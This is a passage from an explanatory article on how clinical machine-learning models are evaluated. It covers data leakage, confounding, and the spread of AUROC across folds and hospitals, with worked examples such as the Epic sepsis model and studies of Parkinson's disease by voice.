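The small spread is not evidence of a flaw, either. A sound model with a true AUROC of 0.99 would have a similar spread, as would one with an AUROC of 0.80 and about 740 cases per fold. To tell a sound model from a flawed one, a reader has to know how the developers collected and split the data.

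### Several records from one patient

Complete duplicates are an extreme case, but many medical datasets contain several scans, visits or segments of a recording from each person. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) show how this can inflate measured accuracy, using an example of four people tested for Parkinson's disease by walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 meters per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. A model that has no data on the slow healthy person or the fast patient will misclassify both, so its accuracy is about 50 percent. But if each person contributes ten records and the developers split by record, the model only has to learn that 0.4 belongs to a healthy person, and its accuracy is 100 percent.

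Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, measured the effect on three public datasets of EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. They cut each recording into ten-second segments and trained a set of decision trees to distinguish people with schizophrenia from healthy controls. They ran ten-fold cross-validation twice, once with segments assigned to folds at random and once with all of a person's segments in the same fold. These are the accuracies in percent:

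| Dataset | People | Split by segment | Split by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | 84 | 95.4 ± 4.3 | 82.3 ± 7.9 |
| Warsaw | 28 | 97.5 ± 1.1 | 64.7 ± 13.6 |
| Budapest | 77 | 94.4 ± 3.2 | 64.9 ± 9.0 |

Of the datasets, Warsaw had the highest accuracy and smallest spread under the flawed split, but the lowest accuracy and largest spread under the correct one. A newer model pretrained on a very large collection of EEG recordings did no better. Its accuracy on the Warsaw data fell from 98.3 ± 0.3 percent under the flawed split to 73.1 ± 20.0 percent under the correct one.

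Sample size explains much of the change in spread. Twelve minutes of recording from each of 28 people gives about 200 segments per fold. If these segments were independent, an accuracy of 97.5 percent would have a spread of 1.1 percentage points by chance alone, which matches the flawed evaluation. Under the correct split, each fold contains only two or three people, and the spread reflects how little evidence 28 people provide.

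Saeb and colleagues found a similar gap in smartphone data from people doing six everyday activities. With data from two people, splitting by record gave an error rate of 2 percent, while splitting by person gave 27 percent. With 30 people, the error rate from splitting by person fell to between 7 and 9 percent, while the rate from splitting by record hardly changed. They also simulated patients so they could measure each model's true error on new patients, and splitting by person gave estimates much closer to that error. The gap between the two methods narrowed as the number of people grew, because individuals became harder to identify.

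The right split depends on how clinicians will use the model. If it will follow patients already in the training data, Saeb and colleagues recommend training on those patients' earlier records and testing on later ones. Wilimitis and Walsh also accept splitting by record for some diagnoses made at a single encounter. Splitting by patient is safer for a model meant for new patients.

Checking patient identifiers can miss duplicates when developers combine public datasets. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for detecting leakage, reports 21,435 pairs of nearly identical gene-expression samples in an analysis that held out whole studies. Some patients had probably contributed to more than one study under different identifiers. Finding such duplicates requires comparing the samples themselves.

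### Steps taken before the split

Leakage also occurs when developers process the whole dataset before dividing it into folds. Choosing predictors before the split can make noise look informative. With 100 patients, half of them cases, and 1,000 random predictors, the ten predictors that differ most between cases and controls will differ by about 0.58 standard deviations on average, by chance alone. A score that adds up these ten, each with the sign that favors cases, separates the two groups by √10 × 0.58, or about 1.8 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.90.

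If the developers choose the ten predictors using all 100 patients and then cross-validate, the held-out patients show the same difference because their data were used to choose the predictors. The expected AUROC in every fold is about 0.90, although the model is worthless. Choosing the predictors again within each training set lowers the expected AUROC to 0.50. The expected spread over five folds is about 0.07 with the flaw and 0.13 without it.

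Two benchmarks measured the effect of such mistakes by comparing flawed and correct evaluations. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) used eight datasets, and *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) used 2,047, most of them not medical. The table gives the average change in AUROC. Target encoding replaces a category, such as a hospital ward, with the event rate among its patients.

| Mistake | Sharma | Roth |
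|---|---|---|
| Scaling predictors on all the data | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Filling in missing values from all the data | −0.001 | – |
| Selecting predictors on all the data | +0.019 | +0.001, or +0.018 with many predictors |
| Target encoding on all the data | +0.024 | +0.021 |
| Copying test records into the training set | +0.015 | +0.013 to +0.026 |
| Oversampling before the split | – | +0.069 with 2,000 records, +0.247 with 50 |

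Scaling and simple imputation done before the data are split use the test patients' predictors but not their outcomes, and they did almost no harm in either benchmark. Developers should still do both inside the folds, because this takes little effort and other kinds of preprocessing can bias the result. A reviewer with limited time should first check for duplicated patients and for steps that use the outcome.

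Inflation in individual datasets can also be much larger than the average. Roth's average of +0.018 comes from 49 datasets with more than one predictor for every ten records, but inflation reached 0.10 in some of them. Racz and Csukly had about 400 predictors and between 28 and 84 people. When they averaged each person's segments into one record and selected predictors before cross-validation, accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points.

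Oversampling before the split is especially damaging in small datasets. SMOTE may have used a real case in the test fold to create several artificial cases in the training set, and other artificial cases end up in the test fold itself. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues generated 10,000 random points and labeled a random 10 percent of them as cases (*Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, 2020). A classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 on this noise when they applied SMOTE before the split, but only 0.48 when they applied it to the training set alone.

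Vandewiele and colleagues suspected that the data had been oversampled before the split in eleven published studies that predicted preterm birth from electrical recordings of the uterus. All eleven used one public dataset of 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended in preterm birth. The team rebuilt the models and could approach the published results, which included AUROCs as high as 0.99, only by oversampling before the split. When they oversampled afterward, the AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.62.

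Readers can sometimes detect this mistake without rebuilding the model. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) checks whether published scores are arithmetically possible given the number of cases and controls, and uses the preterm birth studies as an example.

A high score on these recordings does not prove that the developers oversampled before the split. *Combination of Feature Selection and Resampling Methods to Predict Preterm Birth* criticizes this practice, avoids it, and still reports an AUROC of 0.945 ± 0.046. However, it used a genetic algorithm to choose its predictors, and such a search can also inflate the score unless the developers repeat it inside every fold.

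### Predictors that give away the outcome

Even with a perfect split, a predictor may record what clinicians did because they already suspected the outcome. Suppose a sepsis model uses antibiotic orders, and by the time it makes its prediction, doctors have ordered antibiotics for 60 percent of the cases and 5 percent of the controls. The AUROC of a yes-or-no predictor is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, so the orders alone give an AUROC of (0.60 + 0.95)/2, or 0.775. In folds of 20 cases and 180 controls, the expected spread of that AUROC is about 0.055, which looks normal.

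Dividing the patients differently won't expose this flaw, because the same doctors' habits are present in every fold. Developers have to remove the predictor or test the model using only data recorded before anyone suspected sepsis. Critics say the Epic sepsis model, a commercial alarm used in American hospitals, has this flaw. The predictor would be legitimate in a model that forecasts demand for beds, but an alarm that depends on it mostly alerts doctors to cases they already suspect.

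Similar inflation occurs when a predictor is part of the outcome's definition. HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose, is a common example, because a value of 6.5 percent or more is one criterion for diabetes. Suppose a model uses HbA1c as a predictor, and 70 of 100 diabetes cases were identified by that same HbA1c result and the other 30 by a doctor on other grounds. The model can rank the 70 above every control, which gives an AUROC of 1 for those cases. Even if its AUROC for the other 30 is only 0.70, its overall AUROC is 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.91. The kidney disease dataset on which five models had a perfect AUROC may have this problem, since its predictors include creatinine, which doctors use to diagnose kidney disease.

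Developers can expose the overlap by dropping the shared measurement or defining the outcome without it. Using today's HbA1c to predict diabetes in five years is fine if the study excludes people who already have diabetes.

*bioLeak* gives some idea of how much such predictors can contribute by comparing a deliberately flawed analysis with a guarded one. Planted predictors that gave away the outcome accounted for 47 percent of the gap in AUROC, and differences in how the two analyses selected predictors and split the data accounted for the rest.

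Missing data can also reveal the outcome. In *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to detect Parkinson's disease from speech tasks such as holding a vowel or retelling a story. Its AUROC was 0.843 with eight tasks that enough cases and controls had completed, and 0.942 with all the available tasks. The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to differences in which tasks people had completed, which can reveal their age and condition.

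### Cases and controls who differ in other ways

Even the AUROC of 0.843 mostly reflected age rather than Parkinson's disease. The recordings come from Bridge2AI, a public collection of voice data from five clinical sites in the United States and Canada. The 106 people with Parkinson's disease had an average age of 72, while the 147 controls had an average age of 45. Voices change with age, so a model can separate the groups by detecting older voices. Age is a confounder here because it differs between cases and controls and also affects the predictors.

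Shukla and colleagues kept all of a person's recordings in the same fold, but that could not help, because every fold had the same age gap. Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, a response to Saeb and colleagues, had already warned that splitting by person leaves an important problem of this kind unsolved. What exposed the confounding was a logistic regression that used only age, tested on the same folds:

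| Participants | Cases, controls | AUROC of voice model | AUROC of age alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 106, 147 | 0.843 | 0.875 |
| Aged 60 to 80 | 84, 45 | 0.787 | 0.568 |
| Aged 60 to 80, model retrained on them | 84, 45 | 0.798 | 0.555 |
| Aged 60 to 80, United States only | 39, 45 | 0.726 | – |
| US pairs matched on age and sex | 28, 28 | 0.760 | 0.504 |

Among all participants, age alone predicted Parkinson's disease about as well as the 86-million-parameter network. The network still did clearly better than age among people aged 60 to 80, so it probably detects some real effect of the disease. Shukla and colleagues consider the AUROC of 0.726, calculated without the Canadians, the least confounded estimate. All 62 Canadians were cases, so the model could have learned to recognize Canadian recordings. Even 0.726 may be slightly too high, because they used the held-out fold to decide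 when to stop training, a mistake that raised AUROC by 0.008 on average in Roth's benchmark.

The fold spread was also misleading here. The mean AUROC over the folds was 0.866 with a spread of 0.037 in the full group, and 0.805 with a spread of 0.085 after retraining on people aged 60 to 80. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives an expected spread of 0.086 for folds of that size, so the less confounded evaluation looked less stable mainly because it had fewer participants. Shukla and colleagues instead interpret the larger spread as substantial instability.

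They could not repeat the analysis for dementia, where age alone had an AUROC of 0.905 and the voice model 0.895. Only two of the Americans aged 60 to 80 had dementia, and all the Canadians in that analysis had it, so nobody can separate the effect of the disease from that of the country with those data.

Equipment can also be a confounder. If a hospital used one scanner for 80 percent of its cases and 20 percent of its controls, a model that only identified the scanner would have an AUROC of 0.80. Zhao and Gutman (2026), in *Cross-disorder Learning of Imaging-derived Joint Mophometric Markers in Alzheimer's and Parkinson's Diseases*, warn that brain-scan classifiers can score well by picking up such site effects, or a patient's age or sex. Calculating a separate AUROC for each scanner would expose the problem, if each scanner was used for both cases and controls.

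These checks take little effort, but researchers rarely do them. Participants in a training event noticed the age gap in Bridge2AI within hours, although they had no experience in voice research. Shukla and colleagues reviewed 13 published voice studies of Parkinson's disease. Seven reported the ages of both cases and controls, and none tested a model that used only demographic data.

### Datasets that are too easy

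Some public datasets produce near-perfect scores without any leakage. In Sharma's benchmark, correctly evaluated models had an average AUROC of 0.985 on a breast cancer dataset and 0.997 on a wine dataset. Mistakes are also harder to detect when scores are near-perfect. Target encoding before the split raised the AUROC by 0.098 on a harder dataset but had practically no effect on the wine data, where there was almost no room for improvement.

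Synthetic records can be even easier to predict. The diabetes study with an AUROC of 0.998 oversampled inside the folds, so oversampling before the split cannot explain its score. The data may be synthetic, however, and that could explain it. Rearranging the folds cannot reveal that a dataset is synthetic. Developers can check whether one or two predictors do nearly as well as the full model, but they also need to trace the records to their source and test the model on real patients.

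Heavy reuse makes even genuine datasets less informative, because researchers keep the methods that happen to work on them. According to *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, 71 percent of diabetes prediction studies published from 2018 to 2023 trained their models on the same 768 records of Pima women in Arizona. In schizophrenia research, 43 of the 95 papers that Racz and Csukly reviewed used the Warsaw recordings of 28 people.

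### How common leakage is

Racz and Csukly found leakage in 74 of the 119 evaluations in those 95 papers and no leakage in 25. They could not judge the other 20 because the methods were not described well enough. The median best reported accuracy was 97 percent with leakage and 86 percent without. The studies used different data and models, so leakage may not account for the whole difference.

Leakage seems to be less common in some related fields. In *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, Young, Gates and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 studies and rated 27 as low-risk, 11 as moderate-risk and 6 as high-risk. One of the studies reported 94 percent accuracy when it split its data by image slice but 66 percent when it split by patient. The share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7 percent in 2016–2019 to 9.5 percent in 2022–2023, but the earlier period included only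 three studies. Most of the 44 studies (79.5 percent) did not control for confounders such as age, sex and scanner.

*Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, a 2026 review of 91 studies, rated 93.4 percent of them at low risk of leakage. Its reviewers relied on each paper's description of its methods, and they acknowledge that they could have missed unreported leakage. According to Roth, a survey by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had listed 648 papers affected by leakage across 30 scientific fields by mid-2024. The problem is widespread, but the survey's count does not measure the share of papers affected.

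Reviewers often have only a written description to work from. Only 3 of the 95 schizophrenia papers shared their code. Vandewiele and colleagues had to reimplement more than fifty predictors to confirm what had gone wrong in the preterm birth studies.

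## Performance in other hospitals and later years

A clinical risk model can be free of leakage and still perform differently at another hospital, because cross-validation tests it only on patients from its original source. For example, researchers tested one model of death from COVID-19 on 24 groups of hospital patients in 16 countries. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model's average AUROC was 0.77, but that in a new group of patients it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) could be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89. At 0.23, the model would predict more than four deaths for every one that occurred, and at 1.89 it would predict only about half of the deaths.

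### Why performance changes

Hospitals see different patients, even when they apply the same admission criteria. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of several ovarian cancer models at 17 centers in seven countries. In the nine largest centers, the average age of patients ranged from 43 to 56. At specialist oncology centers, 26 percent of patients had a malignant tumor, compared with 10 percent elsewhere. Every model had a higher AUROC at the oncology centers (0.90 to 0.95) than at the other centers (0.85 to 0.93). Developers who cross-validated only on oncology patients would not have seen the lower figures.

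Prevalence also differs between hospitals. These differences change AUPRC but are a poor guide to calibration, as with the coronary model in Innsbruck. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) gives the example of a German score that predicts whether the heart of a patient in cardiac arrest will start beating again. Two European studies, in which this happened in 44 and 50 percent of patients, found calibration problems in some subgroups. Another study found good calibration, even though its rate of only 28 percent suggested a setting less similar to the one where the score was developed.

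Hospitals also measure and record the same things differently. In *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*, Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020) studied clinical examples in which a predictor was measured differently in development and validation. AUROC changed by up to 0.08 in either direction, and calibration slopes ranged from 0.50 to 1.67.

Calibration can get worse even when a new hospital measures a predictor more accurately. Suppose a model was developed with single, noisy blood pressure readings. The noise weakens the apparent link between blood pressure and the event, so the model learns a small coefficient. At a hospital that averages several careful readings, that coefficient is too small, and the predicted risks vary less than they should.

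Clinicians' judgments vary too. In one study that Van Calster and colleagues cite, eight radiologists rated the same 100 liver scans for signs that a cancer had invaded small blood vessels, and the AUROC of their ratings ranged from 0.60 to 0.74. Whether a patient is recorded as having the outcome can also depend on who looks for it and how. The 27 studies in one review of delirium models used at least ten methods to detect delirium, from bedside questionnaires to reading charts afterward, and the share of patients with delirium varied widely.

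Changes in treatment can alter how much risk a predictor indicates. In *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict death within a year of a heart transplant, using American operations from 2000 to 2016, and tested them on operations from 2020 to 2022. A 2018 policy changed which patients got priority for a donor heart. The share of recipients in intensive care before the operation rose from 29.5 to 55.1 percent, and the share with a balloon pump supporting the heart rose from 5.7 to 27.9 percent, but one-year mortality fell slightly, from 10.6 to 9.3 percent. A model that had learned to treat a balloon pump as a sign of very high risk could therefore overestimate risk under the new policy.

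A useful model can also make its own predictions look too high. If it prompts doctors to treat high-risk patients effectively, fewer of those patients will have the event than it predicted.

Over several years, such changes usually damage calibration more than discrimination. Van Calster and colleagues describe acute kidney injury models trained on 2003 data from American veterans' hospitals and followed until 2012. The AUROC stayed at about 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated risk as the incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7 to 6.2 percent.

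EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, drifted much further. In records of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, the model predicted that 5.6 percent of patients would die in 2001, and 4.1 percent did. By 2011, it predicted 7.6 percent and 2.8 percent died, so the ratio of observed to predicted deaths had fallen from 0.73 to 0.37. The AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 without any steady decline, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed the problem.

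### Similar patients or a wrong model

A model's AUROC can be lower at a new hospital even when its predicted risks are correct there. This can happen when the patients are more alike, because their risks differ less and are harder to rank. The table shows the model from the two-hospital calibration example applied to two more invented hospitals. Each cell gives the number of patients, with the number of events in parentheses.

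| Predicted risk | Development hospital | Hospital with similar patients | Hospital where the risks are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 (10) | 0 | 500 (37) |
| 10% | 300 (30) | 600 (60) | 300 (30) |
| 20% | 150 (30) | 400 (80) | 150 (20) |
| 60% | 50 (30) | 0 | 50 (13) |
| Observed AUROC | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AUROC if all predicted risks were right | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

The hospital whose patients are similar to one another treats its lowest-risk patients elsewhere and sends its highest-risk patients to a specialist unit, so everyone left has a predicted risk of 10 or 20 percent. Those predictions are exactly right, but the AUROC is only 0.60. The hospital where the predictions are wrong has the same mix of predicted risks and the same total of 100 events as the development hospital. But its patients with a predicted risk of 2 percent have an actual risk of 7 percent, and those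 with a predicted risk of 60 percent have an actual risk of 26 percent.

The bottom row gives the expected AUROC, which distinguishes the two situations. Statisticians call it the model-based c-statistic and can calculate it from the predicted risks alone. For example, 400 patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent should include 80 cases and 320 controls. If the expected and observed AUROC both fall, the patients are more alike. If only the observed AUROC falls, the model is wrong in that setting. Recalibration could correct the risks there, but it would leave the AUROC at 0.60.

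Both explanations can apply at once. In an external validation of 104 cardiovascular models, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in the external data. Adjusting for differences in patients raised the external median to 0.68, so Van Calster and colleagues attribute about a third of the drop to the external patients being more similar to one another. The external data came from clinical trials, which often select a narrow range of patients.

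*Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* (2024) makes the same comparison for a model that predicts recovery after bleeding from a burst brain aneurysm. In the IMASH trial, the observed AUROC was 0.52, but the predicted risks implied 0.78. That gap suggests the model was wrong for those patients. The paper instead attributes the drop in AUROC to patient mix, and it cites miscalibration as the cause of drops in datasets where the two figures nearly agree. These explanations appear to be reversed, because the AUROC implied by the predicted risks already accounts for how alike the patients are.

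### The between-setting spread

*Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* (van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the best general estimate of how much a model's AUROC varies between settings. The study used Tufts Medical Center's registry of cardiovascular prediction models, 469 of which had at least one published external validation, with 1,603 validations in total.

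Van Leeuwen and colleagues assumed that a model's measured AUROC differs from its average because settings differ and samples are finite. The between-setting spread is the standard deviation of the differences due to setting. Half of the models had two validations or fewer, which is far too few to estimate a spread for each model, so the researchers estimated how the spread is distributed across all 469 models. The mean spread was 0.055, with a standard deviation of 0.015. Under the log-normal distribution they used, about 95 percent of models would have a spread between 0.03 and 0.09.

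They then used this distribution as the starting assumption for any single model, an approach called empirical Bayes. For a model with only one or two validations, the estimated spread is close to the typical one, and the model's own results count for more as validations accumulate.

The usual methods estimate the spread in AUROC between settings from the model's own validations, and they often estimate it as zero. If the true spread is 0.05 and a model has two validations, each with a standard error of 0.027, the two AUROCs will be close enough for the standard formula to give a spread of exactly zero about 37 percent of the time. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found that with fewer than five validations, the usual methods grossly underestimate the uncertainty about the AUROC in a new setting. The researchers' own intervals contained that AUROC nearly as often as intended.

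The running example has an AUROC of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.027. Adding a between-setting spread of 0.05 gives a total standard deviation of

√(0.027² + 0.05²) = 0.057.

The 95 percent prediction interval, the range in which the model's AUROC at one new hospital should fall, is therefore about 0.69 to 0.91. The confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.85 covers only the uncertainty from the limited number of patients. With 10,000 patients from the original hospital instead of 1,000, the confidence interval would shrink to about 0.78 to 0.82, but the prediction interval would shrink only to 0.70 to 0.90.

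Even this calculation is somewhat optimistic, because it treats 0.80 as an estimate of the average AUROC over all hospitals, and the development hospital's own AUROC may well be above or below that average. Counting the between-setting spread once for the development hospital and once for the new one gives an interval of 0.65–0.95. Ten times as many patients from the development hospital would narrow this only to 0.66–0.94, whereas testing at four hospitals with 1,000 patients each would narrow it to 0.69–0.91.

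The between-setting spread is about as large as the fold spread of 0.061 expected from chance alone in the running example, so the two are easy to confuse. With ten times as many patients, the expected fold spread would fall to 0.019, but the between-setting spread would not change.

The figure of 0.05 comes only from published validations of cardiovascular models. It is a reasonable default for other conditions when no better estimate is available, but the true spread for a particular model could be quite different.

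### What reviews of other conditions found

Reviews that pool many different models report even wider prediction intervals. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, combined 34 studies and found an average AUROC of 0.913, with a confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933 and a prediction interval of 0.660 to 0.983. *Risk prediction models for prolonged postoperative opioid use* found an average of 0.794 over 35 estimates, with a confidence interval of 0.751 to 0.832 and a prediction interval of 0.512 to 0.934. A hospital that relied only on the confidence intervals would be much too sure of the AUROC it could expect.

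These prediction intervals reflect differences between models as well as between settings, so they describe the performance expected from a comparable model in a new setting, not from one fixed model. The sepsis average is probably too high because, where a study tested several models, Lee and colleagues used the best clinically relevant one or the one its researchers had named as primary. They also warn that the 34 studies do not represent 34 separate groups of patients, since 13 used MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, two versions of a public database from one Boston hospital.

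A fair comparison of internal and external results requires both figures for the same model. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) collected such pairs for models that warn of deterioration in intensive care, in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*. Of 572 studies, only 84 had tested their model at a hospital that contributed nothing to its development. The external AUROC was lower by 0.037 on average, and by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies. The change ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391, far more variation than chance would explain. If the average drop applied to the running example, the simpler prediction interval would shift down to about 0.65 to 0.87.

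Part of that drop may come from selection, since Rockenschaub and colleagues recorded results for the algorithm that had done best internally. The evidence also covers few hospitals. MIMIC and another American database, eICU, appeared in 83 percent of the validated studies, and 43 percent used nothing else. A model trained on one that also performs well on the other has passed a useful test, but hospitals elsewhere may record their data quite differently.

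Average AUROC does not always fall when models are tested externally or in a later period. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026) reports a pooled AUROC of 0.86 both for all studies and for the 241 that tested their models in one of these ways. The two groups contain different models, so this comparison cannot show how much any one model's AUROC fell. Results also varied extremely widely among the 241 studies, so a hospital choosing a single model would still face a wide range of possible AUROCs.

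### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, built a sepsis alarm into its software. The first version was a regression with the same coefficients at every hospital. Epic reported a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model's AUROC, based on three sites. Many hospitals adopted the model before anyone outside the company had published a large evaluation.

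In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and co-workers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, where its AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18 percent of patients but caught only a third of those with sepsis. Of the flagged patients, 12 percent had sepsis. Michigan could not have predicted this from Epic's confidence interval, which described uncertainty about the average at hospitals like the original three.

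A Michigan study published in 2024 by Fahad Kamran and co-workers measured how much the model depended on what clinicians already suspected. The AUROC was 0.62 when the researchers counted every prediction made before a patient met the formal definition of sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to act, for example by ordering a blood culture or giving antibiotics.

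*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the sepsis model, one of which covered nine hospital systems. The average AUROC was 0.65, and the whole confidence interval (0.61 to 0.70) was below the figure Epic had reported. The gap was much smaller for Epic's unplanned readmission model, which had a pooled AUROC of 0.70 compared with the 0.73 Epic had reported from one site. A developer's own figure can therefore be nearly right or far too high, and hospitals can't tell which from the figure alone.

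Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it uses an ensemble of decision trees and a newer definition of sepsis, and is trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it in 2026 on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92.

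That looks like a large improvement, but the figures are not directly comparable with those for the first version. Each health system has its own locally trained model, so the range from 0.82 to 0.92 describes how well Epic's procedure works in different places. The study also found that only a small share of flagged patients were true cases and that the alert burden was heavy. It recommends that hospitals validate the model locally.

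The timing of predictions still matters for the new version, whose predictors include medications and procedures. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another 2026 evaluation, notes that many studies judge such a model by one summary per patient, such as the highest score during the stay. If that score can come after a doctor ordered antibiotics, the AUROC will again partly reflect what clinicians already knew. Readers therefore need to know the cutoff time for predictions before they compare a new AUROC with the 0.47 or the 0.62.

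### A model that held up at a second hospital

AUROC fell much less when a delirium model from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, which combines structured records with clinicians' written notes, was tested at another hospital. The original paper, *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification*, reports that the detection rate rose fourfold during 13 months of live use at Mount Sinai Hospital. Yesil (2026), in *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing*, summarizes a follow-up study in *JAMA Network Open*, in which researchers ran the model at Mount Sinai Morningside without retraining it. The AUROC was 0.91 there, compared with 0.94 at the original hospital, even though the Morningside patients were older and differed in race, diagnoses and dementia rates.

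At Morningside, 25.9 percent of the patients the model flagged had delirium, compared with 19.4 percent at the original hospital. The share was higher at Morningside even though the AUROC was lower there, which could be because delirium was more common or the threshold was different.

The result shows, as Yesil concludes, that such models can keep their discrimination at separate facilities without local tuning. But Morningside belongs to the same health system as the original hospital, so its documentation and training may be more similar than an unrelated hospital's would be. The way the model is used could also inflate its AUROC. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Model Improves Delirium Prediction, Leading to Better Health Outcomes* (2025), a specially trained team assesses the patients the model flags. If the AUROC relied on diagnoses from those assessments, flagged patients were more likely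 to be counted as cases than equally confused patients the model had missed.

*Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care* describes another delirium model, for older patients in intensive care, that did worse. Its AUROC fell from about 0.85 internally to between 0.74 and 0.78 in an outside database. Neither model's result is surprising given a between-setting spread of 0.05.

### How far one external validation can mislead

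A single external validation gives a noisy estimate of a model's performance. If a model's AUROC averages 0.80 across hospitals, with a spread of 0.05 between them, a validation with 100 cases and 900 controls will give 0.85 or more about one time in five, and 0.75 or less equally often. Developers who test the model at three hospitals and publish only the best result will report about 0.85 on average. Van Calster and colleagues question journals' demands for "an external validation" partly because such demands may encourage this selective reporting.

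The aneurysm study demonstrates the problem with real patients. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* used data on 11,931 patients from 14 trials and registries. Its researchers fitted the model to 13 of the datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until they had 14 external validations of essentially the same model. These were the results:

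| Measure | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Calibration intercept | −0.06 | −1.40 | 0.75 |
| Calibration slope | 0.96 | 0.53 | 1.31 |

Bootstrap internal validation had given an AUROC of 0.77 (confidence interval 0.76 to 0.79). A team that validated the model only in the IMASH trial would have concluded that it was useless, while a team with only the registry that scored 0.84 would have reported that it did better on new patients than on the patients used to develop it. The predicted risks were badly wrong in some datasets, even though the calibration averages are close to ideal.

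The researchers also tried to measure how different the datasets were by training a second model to distinguish patients in the development data from those in the validation data. The more accurately it does this, the more the two groups differ, and the more impressive a good AUROC for the prediction model is in the validation data. In five of the datasets, the second model had an AUROC above 0.80, yet the prediction model still ranked patients reasonably well.

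In a dataset from Leeds, the patients were harder to tell apart (0.69), but the prediction model's AUROC was only 0.66. The paper takes this as a sign of poor performance even among similar patients. However, the confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.79 includes the internal AUROC of 0.77, so the lower AUROC in Leeds may be due to chance.

### Holding out one hospital at a time

The procedure that produced those 14 results is called internal-external cross-validation. It works like ordinary cross-validation, except that each fold is a whole hospital, study or region. With eight hospitals, the steps are:

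1. Set one hospital aside.
2. Run the entire modeling procedure, including tuning and the selection of predictors, on the other seven.
3. Test the resulting model at the hospital left out, and record its AUROC, calibration intercept and slope, each with a standard error.
4. Repeat for every hospital.
5. Combine the eight results in a meta-analysis to estimate the average, the between-setting spread and a prediction interval.
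6. Fit the final model to the data from all eight hospitals.

Suppose each of eight hospitals has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the event, and the eight AUROCs average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.057. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.027. Subtracting the variances gives a standard deviation between hospitals of √(0.057² − 0.027²), or 0.050. If the developers had instead divided the same 8,000 patients at random into eight folds, the expected standard deviation across folds would be only about 0.027, because every fold would contain patients from all the hospitals. The spread across random folds therefore doesn't measure the differences between hospitals.

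The prediction interval for a ninth hospital is

average AUROC ± t × √(between-setting spread² + standard error of the average²),

where t is about 2.4 with eight hospitals. The standard error of the average is 0.057/√8, or 0.020, which gives an interval of about 0.67 to 0.93. It is wider than 0.69 to 0.91 because eight hospitals provide only a rough estimate of the spread.

Results from other regions are also useful for planning a validation study. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* used a COVID-19 model's results from different regions of the United Kingdom to describe the uncertainty about its performance in London. According to the paper, the confidence bands in the original study could not be used for this because they described the average over regions.

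Moayedikia, Fin and Wiil (2025), in *Dual-Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Prognostication*, held out each of eight Alzheimer's research centers in turn. One of their two models uses spinal fluid proteins and other information from a first visit to predict a person's course of decline, including the initial severity of impairment. It explained 39 percent of the variation in initial severity in an ordinary held-out test set, but between 3 and 62 percent at the eight centers. A random test set combines the centers into one figure, so it would not have shown that the model could barely predict initial severity at one of them. Some centers had fewer than 30 patients, so chance accounts for part of the range.

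Their other model predicts how soon people will develop dementia, and its results are harder to interpret. The table shows its C-index, a version of AUROC for predicting the order in which events happen:

| Evaluation | Mean C-index | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 0.807 | 0.019 |
| One center held out at a time | 0.938 | 0.023 |

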